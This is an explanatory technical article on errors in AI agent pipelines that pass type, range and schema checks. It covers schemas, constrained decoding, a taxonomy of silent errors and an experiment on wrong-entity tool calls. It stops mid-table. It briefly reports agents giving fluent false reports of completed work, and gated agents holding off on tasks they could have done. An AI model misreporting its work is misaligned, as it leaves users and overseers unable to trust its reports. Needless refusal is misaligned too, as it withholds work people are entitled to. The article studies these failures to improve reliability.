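# Errors in AI agent pipelines that pass type, range and schema checks

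## How agent pipelines work and what their checks examine

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, reading their results and choosing again. The model produces only text. To use anything outside the conversation, such as a calendar or a mailbox, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software containing a tool name and arguments. An agent pipeline is a chain of model calls, tool calls and messages in which each output becomes a later input. Ordinary software has to read many of these messages, so developers put checks between the steps. These checks typically test form, such as whether every required field is present and whether a numeric field contains a number. A message can pass all of them and still be wrong about the world or about what the user wanted. No error message appears, and later steps may build on the mistake.

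Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 someone writes to an agent with access to a work calendar: "Can we move the launch review with Alex to Thursday at 3, once the client agrees, and tell the attendees?" The agent calls `move_event(event_id="EV-2041", start="2026-12-10T15:00")`. The start time matches the request, since the 10th is a Thursday, and the calendar software accepts the call, but whether the call is right depends on facts it doesn't contain.

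### From a request to a tool call

Before a model can move a meeting, it needs a list of the tools it may use. VS Code, Claude Code, Cursor and other applications can supply that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The MCP *Tools* specification (2026) defines each tool with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. A schema is a machine-readable definition of the fields, types, ranges and listed values a message may contain. The calendar in the example might offer `find_events` to search, `move_event` to change a start time and `send_message` to write to people.

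The Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, a guide for developers, breaks one use of a tool into six steps:

1. The application sends the user's question to the model, with the name, description and schema of every available tool.
2. The model picks a tool and writes a call, filling in the arguments.
3. The application forwards the call to the server, the program that runs the tool.
4. The server's software checks the arguments against the schema and, if they pass, runs the tool's code.
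5. The server sends back the result.
6. The model reads the result and writes its answer.

An agent repeats this loop when, at step six, it writes another call instead of an answer. For the launch review, the first call is probably a search that returns a short list of events with their identifiers. The model then copies one identifier, EV-2041, into `move_event`. Nothing in the protocol ties the two calls together. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shopping cart, where one tool creates the cart and returns a code that the model has to copy into each later call. The protocol treats both that code and EV-2041 as ordinary strings. The link between EV-2041 and the meeting the user has in mind exists only in the text the model has read.

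A pipeline can also divide the work. The agent with the calendar might leave contacting the client to a second agent that handles correspondence. This is a handoff, in which one agent or context window (the text a model can read at once) passes unfinished work to another through a message or summary. The receiving agent may have little else to go on. If the message is free text, a schema can check little more than that it is a string and perhaps its length.

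### What a schema enforces

JSON is a plain-text format for named values, and JSON Schema is the language in which MCP tools describe the arguments they accept. A schema for `move_event` could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "event_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^EV-[0-9]{4}$"
    },
    "start": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}T[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}$"
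    },
    "duration_minutes": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 15,
      "maximum": 480
    },
    "visibility": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["public", "private"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["event_id", "start"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines what each keyword does. The `required` list names the fields that must be present, so a call without `start` fails. `type` sets the kind of value, so the bare number 2041 fails as an `event_id`, which must be a string. `minimum` and `maximum` set an inclusive range, here 15 minutes to eight hours. `enum` lists the only values a field may take, so "secret" fails as a `visibility`. Setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out any field the schema does not name, such as an `attendee` field made up by the model.

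The `pattern` keyword holds a regular expression, which is a template for text. An `event_id` must be "EV-" followed by four digits. The marks `^` and `$` tie the template to the start and end of the text; without them, "old-EV-20417" would pass because part of it matches. The template for `start` fixes only the positions of the digits and separators, so "2026-13-45T99:99" would pass. A stricter pattern could exclude a thirteenth month. JSON Schema also has a `format` keyword with a "date-time" setting, but validators leave that check off by default, and it requires seconds and an offset from universal time, which this calendar's shorter form lacks. Even when the check is on, `format` covers only syntax. Dusseault and colleagues do not expect a validator to find out, by sending an email or by other means, whether the thing an address or name refers to exists.

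The agent's call goes through these rules as follows.

| Part of the call | Rule | What the call contains | Verdict | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The server must offer the tool | `move_event` | Accepted | Whether the user wanted a change at all |
| `event_id` | Required; string; "EV-" and four digits | "EV-2041" | Accepted | Which meeting this is, and whether it exists |
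| `start` | Required; string; date, "T", time | "2026-12-10T15:00" | Accepted | The time zone, and whether the slot is free |
| `duration_minutes` | Optional; whole number from 15 to 480 | Absent | Accepted | Whether the new slot is long enough |
| `visibility` | Optional; "public" or "private" | Absent | Accepted | Who should see the change |
| Any other field | Forbidden | None | Accepted | Whether the client has agreed |

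The gaps in the last column follow from the draft standard, which says a validation keyword must not accept or reject input on the basis of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input. Dusseault and colleagues allow for outside verification that queries other data, but they place it beyond the scope of the standard. The validator therefore cannot check the calendar, the clock or the user's message. If a colleague deletes the launch review at noon, the call still passes validation at one o'clock.

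A schema may also omit rules it could include. Google Calendar caps its `maxResults` setting at 250 entries, but *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) points out that this cap appears in the description, not in the schema. *SilentProbe* (2026), a test of commercial tools, found that values that break limits stated only in prose still pass validation.

The tool's own code can check things that the schema does not. In one example from Model Context Protocol, a model calls a tool to fetch a note with the identifier "drafts". The identifier is a string, so it passes the schema check, but the tool finds no such note and returns an error listing the notes that exist. A lookup of this kind would catch an invented EV-9999, but not EV-2041 if that identifier belongs to a real meeting that the user did not mean.

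A model can often easily fix an error that a check catches, provided it can read the error text. The Model Context Protocol proposal *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, since adopted, describes a flight-booking tool whose schema checks the format of the departure date and whose code checks whether the date has passed. When users gave only a day and month, the coding assistant Cursor typically sent dates in 2024. It repeated the same failing call three times because the application did not show the model the error text. The proposal returns such errors to the model so that it can correct itself. A wrong call that is accepted produces no error text to prompt a correction.

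### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent the model from writing malformed calls by using constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a program turns the schema into a grammar, tracks the text written so far and blocks every token that would break the grammar, so the model picks from the remaining tokens. For example, after the model writes "EV-" in the `event_id` field, the grammar allows only digits but doesn't determine which ones the model picks.

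This works very well for format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that when the feature launched in August 2024, the company's new model, with constrained decoding and extra training on complex schemas, matched the schema in 100% of test cases, against under 40% for an older model. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* also guarantees that tool inputs match their schema. A refusal, or a length limit that cuts the output short, can still leave a message that does not fit the schema. Some services also enforce only part of the schema language. AWS's Bedrock service, for example, does not support numeric ranges or string lengths in this mode, so the 15-to-480-minute rule would need a separate validator. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes".

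Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared how often models' function calls were correctly formatted with how often they were correct. He ran small open models on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose scorer compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Each model ran with and without schema enforcement, on five random seeds with 40 items per category.

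| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, constrained | Correct call, free | Correct call, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Enforcing the format changed nothing where it was already valid, and close to half of the well-formed calls were still wrong. Qwen3-8B gained 5.5 points, and Verma reads this as consistent with enforcement recovering calls that had the right content but an invalid format. These are small models, and their error rates do not carry over to the strongest current systems. Well-formed calls can still be wrong in those systems, however, because the grammar contains no information about which call the user needs.

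Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found the same division in five even smaller models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema; with constraints, all of them did. The constraints also corrected some wrong answers. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and they wrote the correct numbers once the grammar required numbers. Other failures remained. One task called for a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model never produced the `send_email` call under any setting, because a single call satisfied the schema. Another model made both calls and received full marks, though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Larger schemas would not obviously help in either case. The remaining errors in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference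 over Finite Automata* (2026) are less obvious. In one, the model chose a permitted value that was not the expected one, and in another it omitted an optional argument that the request implied.

Enforcing an output format during decoding doesn't improve a model's understanding, but it can change the model's answer. On 200 school-level maths problems, Verma found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.5% when the prompt merely asked for JSON and 55.2% when the decoder enforced it, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) locates the harm in cases where enforcement turns a format failure that software would have caught into a wrong decision that passes the format check.

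A similar problem arises in tool choice. If the grammar allows only tool names, the model must call a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines this effect. Suppose the person asking about the launch review only wanted to know whether Thursday would work. The right response might be a sentence, which the grammar doesn't allow.

### How the accepted call can still be wrong

The call to `move_event` fits its schema, so constrained decoding would not change it. The text of the call is identical in each case below, so a validator that uses only the schema and the input must return the same result every time.

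- EV-2041 is another meeting, such as a launch review with a different Alex.
- The user meant three o'clock in London, and the calendar reads 15:00 as New York time.
- The agent misread the calendar's reply and took a list of busy times for a list of free ones.
- The slot was free when the agent looked, and a colleague has booked it since.
- The agent moves the meeting and never tells the attendees.
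- One agent hands the task to another, and the client's condition drops out of the message between them.
- The user was only asking whether the move was possible.

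## What counts as a locally well-formed error

A locally well-formed error is an output that passes every local check but is still wrong given the state of the world or the user's goal. A local check, such as a type, range or schema check, uses only a single message and fixed rules about its form. *Accuracy*, a guide to the data-quality standard ISO/IEC 25012, similarly separates syntactic accuracy, which concerns a value's form, from semantic accuracy, which concerns its meaning. Batini and Scannapieco's *Data and Information Quality* (2016) includes a table of films that lists Weir as the director of *Casablanca* and Curtiz as the director of *Dead Poets Society*. Both are real directors, so a check against a list of directors would pass, but the names are swapped. The same table contains the title "Rman Holiday", which a check against a list of film titles would catch.

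### The definition

Let m be a message and V(m) the verdict of the local checks on it. Let K(m, w, g) be true when the message is correct given the state of the world, w, and the user's goal, g. The message is a locally well-formed error when

V(m) = accept and K(m, w, g) = false.

V is usually easy to write down. For example, *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) puts a "Schema Gate" in front of each tool call. The gate's only inputs are the arguments and the tool's schema.

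For the call that moves EV-2041, K depends on everything the schema left open, from which meeting the user means to whether the client has agreed. It depends on the state of the world when the call takes effect, so the call doesn't become wrong if a colleague books a clashing meeting an hour later. If the user has not decided, K has no settled value until someone asks.

Counting these errors requires estimating K, and the choice of method can change the result greatly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Its validator passes a run only if the agent used the right tools with the right arguments, left the right state behind and reported values that came from the right results. On the same 306 runs, the older model Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when a program matched its answers against stored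 reference texts and 5.6% under the validator. The reference texts described the task ("Event deleted") and did not contain the answer. The benchmark's stored list of correct calls also contradicted the user's query in 360 of 945 tasks.

The definition also depends on V, so a developer who adds a rule to V turns some locally well-formed errors into rejected calls. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a roughly complementary class. Its "invocation issue" is a call that breaks the tool's specification through a missing parameter, an invalid type or an unknown tool. That class also includes errors that the tool itself reports, so it is slightly broader than schema violations.

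### Why a check on the message alone cannot suffice

The central argument has two premises:

1. A local check depends only on the message, so the same text gets the same verdict in every situation.
2. Some messages are right in one situation and wrong in another.

If the same message makes a correct call in one situation and a wrong call in another, a check that uses only the text must fail in one of them, either by accepting the wrong call or by blocking the correct one.

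Suppose the calendar holds two launch reviews on Wednesday, EV-2041 with Alex Chen and EV-2047 with Alex Novak. If the user means Chen, the call that moves EV-2041 is right. If the user means Novak, it is wrong, and not one character of it has changed. The world can make the difference as well as the goal: the same call is right while Thursday at three is free and wrong once someone has taken the slot. Adding a third verdict such as "ask the user" doesn't rescue the check, because it would then ask in both situations, including the one where the call was fine. (The user's reply would settle the matter, but the reply is new information from outside the message.)

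A check can still choose the verdict that is more often correct. If this exact call appears 100 times and is right in 90 of them, accepting it every time lets 10 wrong calls through, while rejecting it every time blocks 90 correct ones. Accepting at random does no better, because a check that accepts with probability a makes 10a + 90(1 − a) mistakes on average, which is lowest when a is 1. In general, if a share p of identical calls is right, no rule based on the text alone can err less often than the smaller of p and 1 − p.

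### Where the premises fail

Some messages are wrong in every situation, and for those the second premise is false. For example, a stricter schema can reject a thirteenth month without looking anything up. Errors that seem to require knowledge of the world are sometimes of this kind too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines research databases whose APIs (interfaces for other software) may ignore a misnamed filter and return a count that is far too large. A filter name that the database doesn't recognise is wrong whatever the question. On nine real APIs, the researchers altered one filter name in the documentation that the agents read. A local check that compared each request with the published list of names cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%. This check can't catch a correctly named filter with a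 mistyped value, such as the wrong year.

A developer might try to make the local check catch this error by adding a field to the message, such as requiring `move_event` to include the other attendee's name. An agent that has mixed up the two reviews may then write "EV-2041, Alex Chen", which is consistent but still not what the user wanted. Or it may write "EV-2041, Alex Novak", a mismatch that can only be detected by looking at the calendar. The extra field therefore helps only if the check can compare it with information outside the message.

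The first premise fails if a check can consult a database, the current state, the source text, the plan or the user, because the check is then no longer local. If I(w, g) is the information it can consult, the check can distinguish two situations only when I differs between them. A rule that is always right about m therefore exists only if, for any two situations with the same I, m is either correct in both or incorrect in both. A calendar lookup meets this condition when the question is whether Thursday at three is free. It does not when the question is whether the user meant Chen or Novak, because the calendar is the same in either case.

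*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes checks of this wider kind, built for a simulated airline. The airline's cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request for an existing booking, even one that company policy forbids. The researchers put "gates" in front of such tools. These are short pieces of ordinary code that receive the tool name, the arguments and the state of the database, and either allow the call or reject it with a reason. A gate can therefore allow a cancellation for one booking and reject a call of the same form for another, depending on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The gates added little in a retail simulation where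 the tools already enforced their own rules.

A gate needs both access to the state and a correct rule for using it. Of the gates with access, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, but another had a precision of only 5%, so nearly all of its rejections were mistaken.

Dip and colleagues came closer to isolating the information itself. In their test the agent asks how many records meet several conditions, and the faulty service ignores one of them. The reply is a single plausible number. The surrounding software then sends two further queries and tests whether

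N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the count that the service returns. Say a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 50 of them from women. A working service returns 50, 70 and 120, and the sum holds. A service that ignores the donor's sex returns 120 each time, and 120 plus 120 is not 120. Each reply looks fine by itself, and the fault appears only when the three stand side by side.

Dip and colleagues had the same language model judge replies with and without these extra results, and block any it judged unreliable. Across seven open models acting as the agent, 70.8% of answers under faults were wrong when the judge lacked the extra results and 6.1% when it had them. Rules learned from what good replies look like were useless here, since they flagged 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of clean ones. The equation cannot expose a fault that leaves it true. For example, if a tenth of the catalogue's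 records vanished, all three counts could shrink together and the equation would still hold.

### Classifying errors by the missing information

One way to sort locally well-formed errors is by the information that the check lacked. That information is the difference between the situation in which the message was wrong and the most similar situation in which the same message would have been right.

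| Class | In the launch-review example | Information the check lacks | Where a wider check could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | EV-2041 is the review with the other Alex | Which event the identifier picks out, and which one the user means | The calendar record and the user's request |
| Value understood differently | The user meant 15:00 in London, and the calendar uses New York time | The tool's conventions | The tool's documentation and settings |
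| Wrong or misread result | The agent takes busy times for free ones | What the result describes, or whether it is true | The result's source, or a second query |
| Stale observation | A colleague has booked the slot since the agent looked | The state at the moment of action | A fresh read just before the change |
| Omitted step | Nobody tells the attendees | Which steps the task needs and which have happened | The plan and the trace |
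| Misread goal | The user only asked whether Thursday was possible | What the user wanted | The user's words, or the user |
| Handoff loss | "Once the client agrees" drops out between agents | What the sending agent had been told | The original request |
| Altered instruction or claim | "The client may agree" becomes "the client agreed" | What the earlier message stated, and on what evidence | The earlier message |

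When an agent omits a step, it produces no wrong message to check, so the definition needs a larger unit. V and K can apply to the whole list of calls or to the agent's closing report. For example, the report "The meeting has moved and everyone knows" is well formed, but it is false if the agent never sent a message about the change.

Classifying errors by where they occur, such as in a calendar or in email, would be easier but less useful. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) first sorted 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant system by the job or file that had failed. He dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs, and instead grouped failures by how they escaped notice, so that one defence can cover a whole group. Wu and an AI collaborator did the sorting without independent raters, so nobody knows how well others would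 agree with it. Grouping by mechanism is still useful in practice, because rereading the current data before each change protects a calendar, a hotel booking and a shared file in the same way.

The classes overlap. If a handoff drops the client's condition and the receiving agent moves the meeting without asking, the error could be classed as a handoff loss, an omitted step or a misread goal. The primary class depends on the first message in the trace that was wrong but passed its checks, and on what information would have exposed the error at that point. Here that message is the handoff, and the original request would have exposed the missing condition, so the primary class is handoff loss and the later mistakes are consequences of it.

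The same rule applies if a colleague deletes EV-2041 and the calendar reuses the number for another meeting before the agent acts. The call then reaches the wrong event. The error's primary class is a stale observation, although it resembles a wrong referent, because the identifier was right when the agent read it and the check has no information about the change since then.

One message can also contain two independent mistakes, such as the wrong Alex and the wrong time zone. Both deserve recording, but a tally that allows only one label per run needs a fixed order for choosing it. Gurram's validator checks for a missing required call, then wrong parameters, then a wrong final state, then wrong values in the answer, and labels the run by the first error it finds. A run with a missing call and a wrong parameter therefore counts only as "incomplete". This undercounts the later categories,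 which matters when comparing rates across studies.

### How the notion differs from older ones

Engineers had names for several kinds of hidden failure long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from correct service in what a system delivers. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In this vocabulary, an unnoticed wrong event number is a latent error, and a wrongly moved meeting is an unsignalled failure. The paper uses "silent failure" for cases where a system delivers no output at all, whereas work on agents uses the phrase for output that arrives and looks normal.

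A fail-stop failure is the easiest kind to handle. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts before any erroneous change becomes visible to others. Other processors can detect the halt and can still read a protected part of the halted processor's storage. Agents seldom fail this way. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems built on older small models, found that 75.17% of failed runs gave no hard error signal. Reddy and colleagues found the same in 78% of failed runs in their airline simulation.

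Schneider approximated a fail-stop processor by running copies of a program on separate machines and halting when their outputs disagreed. This works because the machines fail independently. Copies of one language model share their training and usually their prompt, so they can all go wrong for the same reason. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 50 tasks. On 19 of them, GPT-5 submitted a wrong solution all five times. Comparing the five solutions would have revealed a problem if they differed, but no vote among them could have picked a correct one.

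Byzantine faults are failures in which a component gives different parts of a system conflicting information. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander and two lieutenants, where one of the three is a traitor. A lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him the order was "retreat". He can't tell whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, so he has to act the same way in both cases. The same reasoning applied to Chen and Novak, and it leads to the result that, with ordinary unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. A locally well-formed error, however, doesn't require conflicting information. An agent can send every attendee the same wrong time, and they will all agree on it. Some engineers use "Byzantine" for any arbitrary misbehaviour, which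 includes these errors too.

Gray failure is the most closely related concept. In a gray failure, an application has problems while its failure detectors report that it is healthy, a mismatch that Wu, following Huang and colleagues, calls differential observability. For example, a disk may become very slow but still answer its health checks. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a version with language models, in which an intermediary program drops one of the user's messages, the model answers without it, and the web layer records a complete success. Wu also describes a worse variant of gray failure, in which a model turns an internal error into a fluent false report. Gray failure is a property of a system and its monitors over some period, while a locally well-formed error is a property of one message. The slow disk may therefore never return a wrong value, and a wrong calendar call can be a locally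 well-formed error even if it sets off an alarm a minute later, when two meetings conflict.

In silent data corruption, a stored or transmitted value changes without any alarm, as when radiation flips a bit in memory. A checksum, a short number computed from the data, can often expose the change because it was computed from the correct original. But if an agent writes EV-2041 instead of EV-2047, the checksum is computed from the wrong identifier and will match it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the related argument that certain network functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at each end of the connection. It adds that a partial version at a lower level of the system may still be worth having for performance. A schema check has much the same value in an agent pipeline.

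Hallucination concerns where a statement comes from. Wu defines fabrication as a lack of grounding rather than as falsehood. In one of his incidents, a model invented instructions to change a security setting on the user's computer, and weeks later their general direction turned out to be relevant to an unrelated fault. An agent that hallucinates the number EV-2041 still makes a correct call if that number happens to belong to the right meeting. A call may also be wrong without any hallucination, for example when the agent faithfully copies EV-2041 from a faulty search result.

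### Borderline cases

A call with the invented identifier EV-9999 is a locally well-formed error if the schema is the only check. If the tool looks up the identifier and returns "not found", the call fails with an explicit error. A tool that creates a new event for any unknown identifier would instead report success and leave a duplicate launch review on the calendar. Because the same call can be harmless or damaging depending on the tool, a count of these errors has to specify which checks it includes.

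A database query that runs but groups by the wrong key is a clearer case. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) imagine an analyst who asks which region earns the most per active customer. A query that groups by sales office runs without error but answers a different question. It would pass a check that the column exists, so catching the error requires knowing what the analyst meant by "region".

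A right answer reached by a wrong step is harder to classify. Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 write queries for 100 database questions under three styles of prompt. It gave 20, 22 and 24 correct answers, of which 11, 13 and 11 came from queries that failed the researchers' checks on the computation. The numbers are small, and because the checks compare each query with a reference, they may have failed some legitimate alternatives. The definition applies to each message separately, so a query that computes something other than what the user asked for is a locally well-formed error even when its answer is correct, and it may return a wrong answer after the next update to the data.

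A calendar agent might note "There is only one launch review this week" when there is more than one, then move the first one on the list. If that review is Chen's, and the user meant Chen's, the call is correct even though the note is false. A second agent that relies on the note could still cancel the wrong meeting.

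## The right tool applied to the wrong person, record or file

A user wants to move the launch review with Alex Novak, but the agent moves EV-2041, the launch review with Alex Chen. The agent has chosen the right tool but the wrong meeting. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) calls this an entity binding failure. An entity is anything a tool can act on, such as a person, an email thread, a file or a customer account. Binding is matching the user's words to one particular entity. The referent of a name or identifier is the entity it actually refers to.

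Let t be the tool the agent calls and e the entity it acts on, and let t* and e* be the tool and the entity that the task requires. The action is an entity binding failure when

t = t* and e ≠ e*.

The definition excludes wrong-tool errors, such as cancelling the review instead of moving it. When a request mentions several entities, matching just one of them to the wrong person, record or file is enough to cause a failure. For example, an agent asked to send Alex the latest launch document fails if it sends the right Alex last month's version.

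### Identifiers that exist and identifiers that don't

Many safeguards check only that an identifier exists, which catches an invented one but not a real one that belongs to the wrong meeting. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) includes a rule for customer-service agents that requires them to verify, before any change, that each referenced record exists and that every identifier came from a tool's output, not from memory or the user's claims. An agent can satisfy this rule by copying EV-2041 from a search result and finding it on the calendar, and still move the wrong meeting. The lookup also returns the attendee's full name, but comparing it with the request doesn't expose the error because the user wrote only "Alex", not "Alex Novak".

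An agent may also check the wrong record before it acts on the right one. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund for a charge called C2. An agent that reads the amount of charge C1 has learnt nothing about C2, even if both are $49.99. The paper's benchmark, SafeActBench, tracks which entity each fact describes and fails any action that the agent takes before reading the required facts about the right entity. In tests of ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it, agents acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted at all, on tasks with a single action. When they gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. The required facts include amounts and permissions as well as identity, so the rates of acting too early don't measure entity binding failure alone, but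 the results suggest that agents make more mistakes before the call than in writing it.

Later steps may not reveal the mistake either, because the resulting records can still agree with one another. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, describes models that call the correct tool on the wrong object, in one case assigning a personnel matter to the wrong employee.

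### Why one phrase fits several records

People refer to things by name, description or date, and rarely by identifier. Suresh Babu and Indukuri sort the resulting confusions by their source:

- Two people or objects share a name, as Alex Chen and Alex Novak do.
- A document exists in several versions, so "the launch plan" could be the draft, the approved copy or a copy that someone edited afterwards.
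- A meeting recurs, and "the launch sync" could be this week's or next week's.
- A customer has related accounts, for example one for the parent company and one for a subsidiary.
- Two records are near-duplicates, such as two bug reports with almost the same title.
- Several systems use the same name. "Launch" may be a calendar event, a mail thread, a folder and a support ticket.

Other information can still single out one target in all of these cases. If Chen's review is the only one that involves a client, the words "once the client agrees" point to it. But some requests fit several targets equally well, and then only the user can say which is right. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) uses "reschedule the meeting", with two matching meetings, as its example of when an agent should ask. Unlike in a request whose aim is unclear, the user here clearly wants a meeting moved. The list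 of failure types that *AgentAtlas* adopts puts wrong targets and other wrong arguments under one heading, so a tally based on it would not separate the wrong meeting from the wrong start time.

### An experiment with 1,800 runs

To isolate these errors, Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Each task had a small store of records that included plausible wrong targets. Five models (two of Amazon's Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

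In four of the methods, the agent was told to act. In the direct method, it read the request and the records and wrote a call. Two others first narrowed the list of tools, one by relevance to the request and the other by which tool the task needed next. The fourth gave the agent a list of candidate entities to choose from. The remaining two methods added a check before the action and let the agent ask a question or hold off.

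| Method | Wrong tool | Wrong entity | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Tools filtered by relevance | 0.0% | 24.0% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Tools filtered by next step | 0.0% | 25.7% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Candidate entities supplied | 0.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Confidence gate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Gate with tool filtering and recorded evidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% | 34.3% |

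Task success means the agent carried out the request on the right entity. Safe success also counts asking or holding off as a success when the request has no single right target. No model chose a wrong tool, so filtering the tools could do little to reduce errors. Supplying the candidates didn't help either, because the agent still had no way to decline when the evidence for one of them was weak.

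The direct method chose the wrong entity in every run on truly ambiguous tasks and on temporal tasks, where the right event depends on a date or on which occurrence the user means. It did so in 20% of runs for both shared names and names used in several systems. It made no such errors on document versions, related accounts, near-duplicates or requests with only one match.

The result for truly ambiguous tasks follows from the design, because the agent had to pick a target and the scoring counted every pick as wrong. The temporal tasks had a right answer, but all five models missed it every time, typically by moving an internal launch sync instead of the intended launch event. These failures are real, but they may be so uniform partly because of how the researchers wrote the tasks.

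The 26.0% average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The published rates fit only one mix, with eight temporal tasks and five truly ambiguous ones. Across five models, those 13 tasks make 65 runs and account for 65 of the direct method's 78 wrong actions. Without them, the same models would have made 13 wrong actions in 235 runs, or 5.5%. Nobody knows which mix resembles a real office, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn against reading their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

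### Acting only on a clear winner

The confidence gate sits between the choice of a tool and the call. The agent first lists the entities that each phrase in the request could refer to. It then gives every candidate a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. If e₁ is the best candidate and e₂ the runner-up, the gate lets the call through only when

s(e₁) > τ and s(e₁) − s(e₂) > δ.

The threshold τ blocks weak matches, and the margin δ blocks near-ties. Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2.

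| Score for Chen's review | Score for Novak's review | Best score above 0.8? | Lead above 0.2? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.41 | Yes | Yes (0.52) | The agent moves Chen's review |
| 0.88 | 0.83 | Yes | No (0.05) | The agent asks the user |

A threshold alone would have let the agent move Chen's review in both cases. But the gate checks only the scores, which can be wrong. For example, the user may have exchanged twenty emails with Chen this week, and the agent may take that as strong evidence for Chen when the user means Novak. The scores are again 0.93 and 0.41, so the gate lets the wrong call through, as it would even with a stricter threshold of 0.9.

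The gate also needs to see both candidates. If the search returns only Chen's review, there is no runner-up to compare it with.

When the gate blocks a call, the agent should ask a question the user can answer easily. Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend naming the candidates and a detail that distinguishes them. "Do you mean the review with Alex Chen or the one with Alex Novak?" is better than "Which review?", particularly if the user has forgotten there are two.

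In the experiment, the gate eliminated wrong-entity actions, but task success fell from 74.0% to 31.7% and safe success from 74.0% to 40.0%. Out of 300 runs, the direct method acted correctly in 222 and wrongly in 78. The gated agents acted correctly in 95 and asked or held off in the other 205, only 25 of which were on truly ambiguous tasks. If all 205 of those runs had led to a question and a helpful answer, the agents would have asked about 2.6 questions for each wrong action avoided. That seems reasonable when the agent is about to delete a customer's record but excessive when it is only opening a document. The test stopped at the question, so it didn't measure how often an answer would have led to the right action.

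The researchers also report that the gated agents never asked a needless question (an over-clarification rate of 0.0%), but they counted needless questions only on tasks with a single plausible match. The direct method made no errors on those tasks or on the ones with document versions, related accounts and near-duplicates, 170 runs in all. The gated agents completed only 95 runs in total, so they must have held off acting in at least 75 of the 170. Many of their questions in those runs were arguably unnecessary, since the direct method got all of these tasks right without asking.

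The gate consisted of prompts that told the model to compare candidates and hold off when unsure. It did not use calibrated numerical scores, so the absence of wrong-target errors doesn't support any particular threshold and margin. The result does show that these models could be made cautious enough to avoid every wrong target in this set of tasks. The stricter gate, which also required the agent to record evidence for its choice, had no errors left to prevent and completed even fewer tasks. Its records could still help someone later work out why the agent chose a certain account.

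### Searches that hide the other match

The search tool determines whether the agent sees a second candidate. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent could search for reservations, open one and cancel it, but it could not undo a cancellation. Sometimes two stored reservations fitted the name equally well, so cancelling either without asking was a guess. The study ran 16 such tasks on 36 earlier agents and on three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

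| What the search returns | Earlier agents that act, on average | Newest models that act |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
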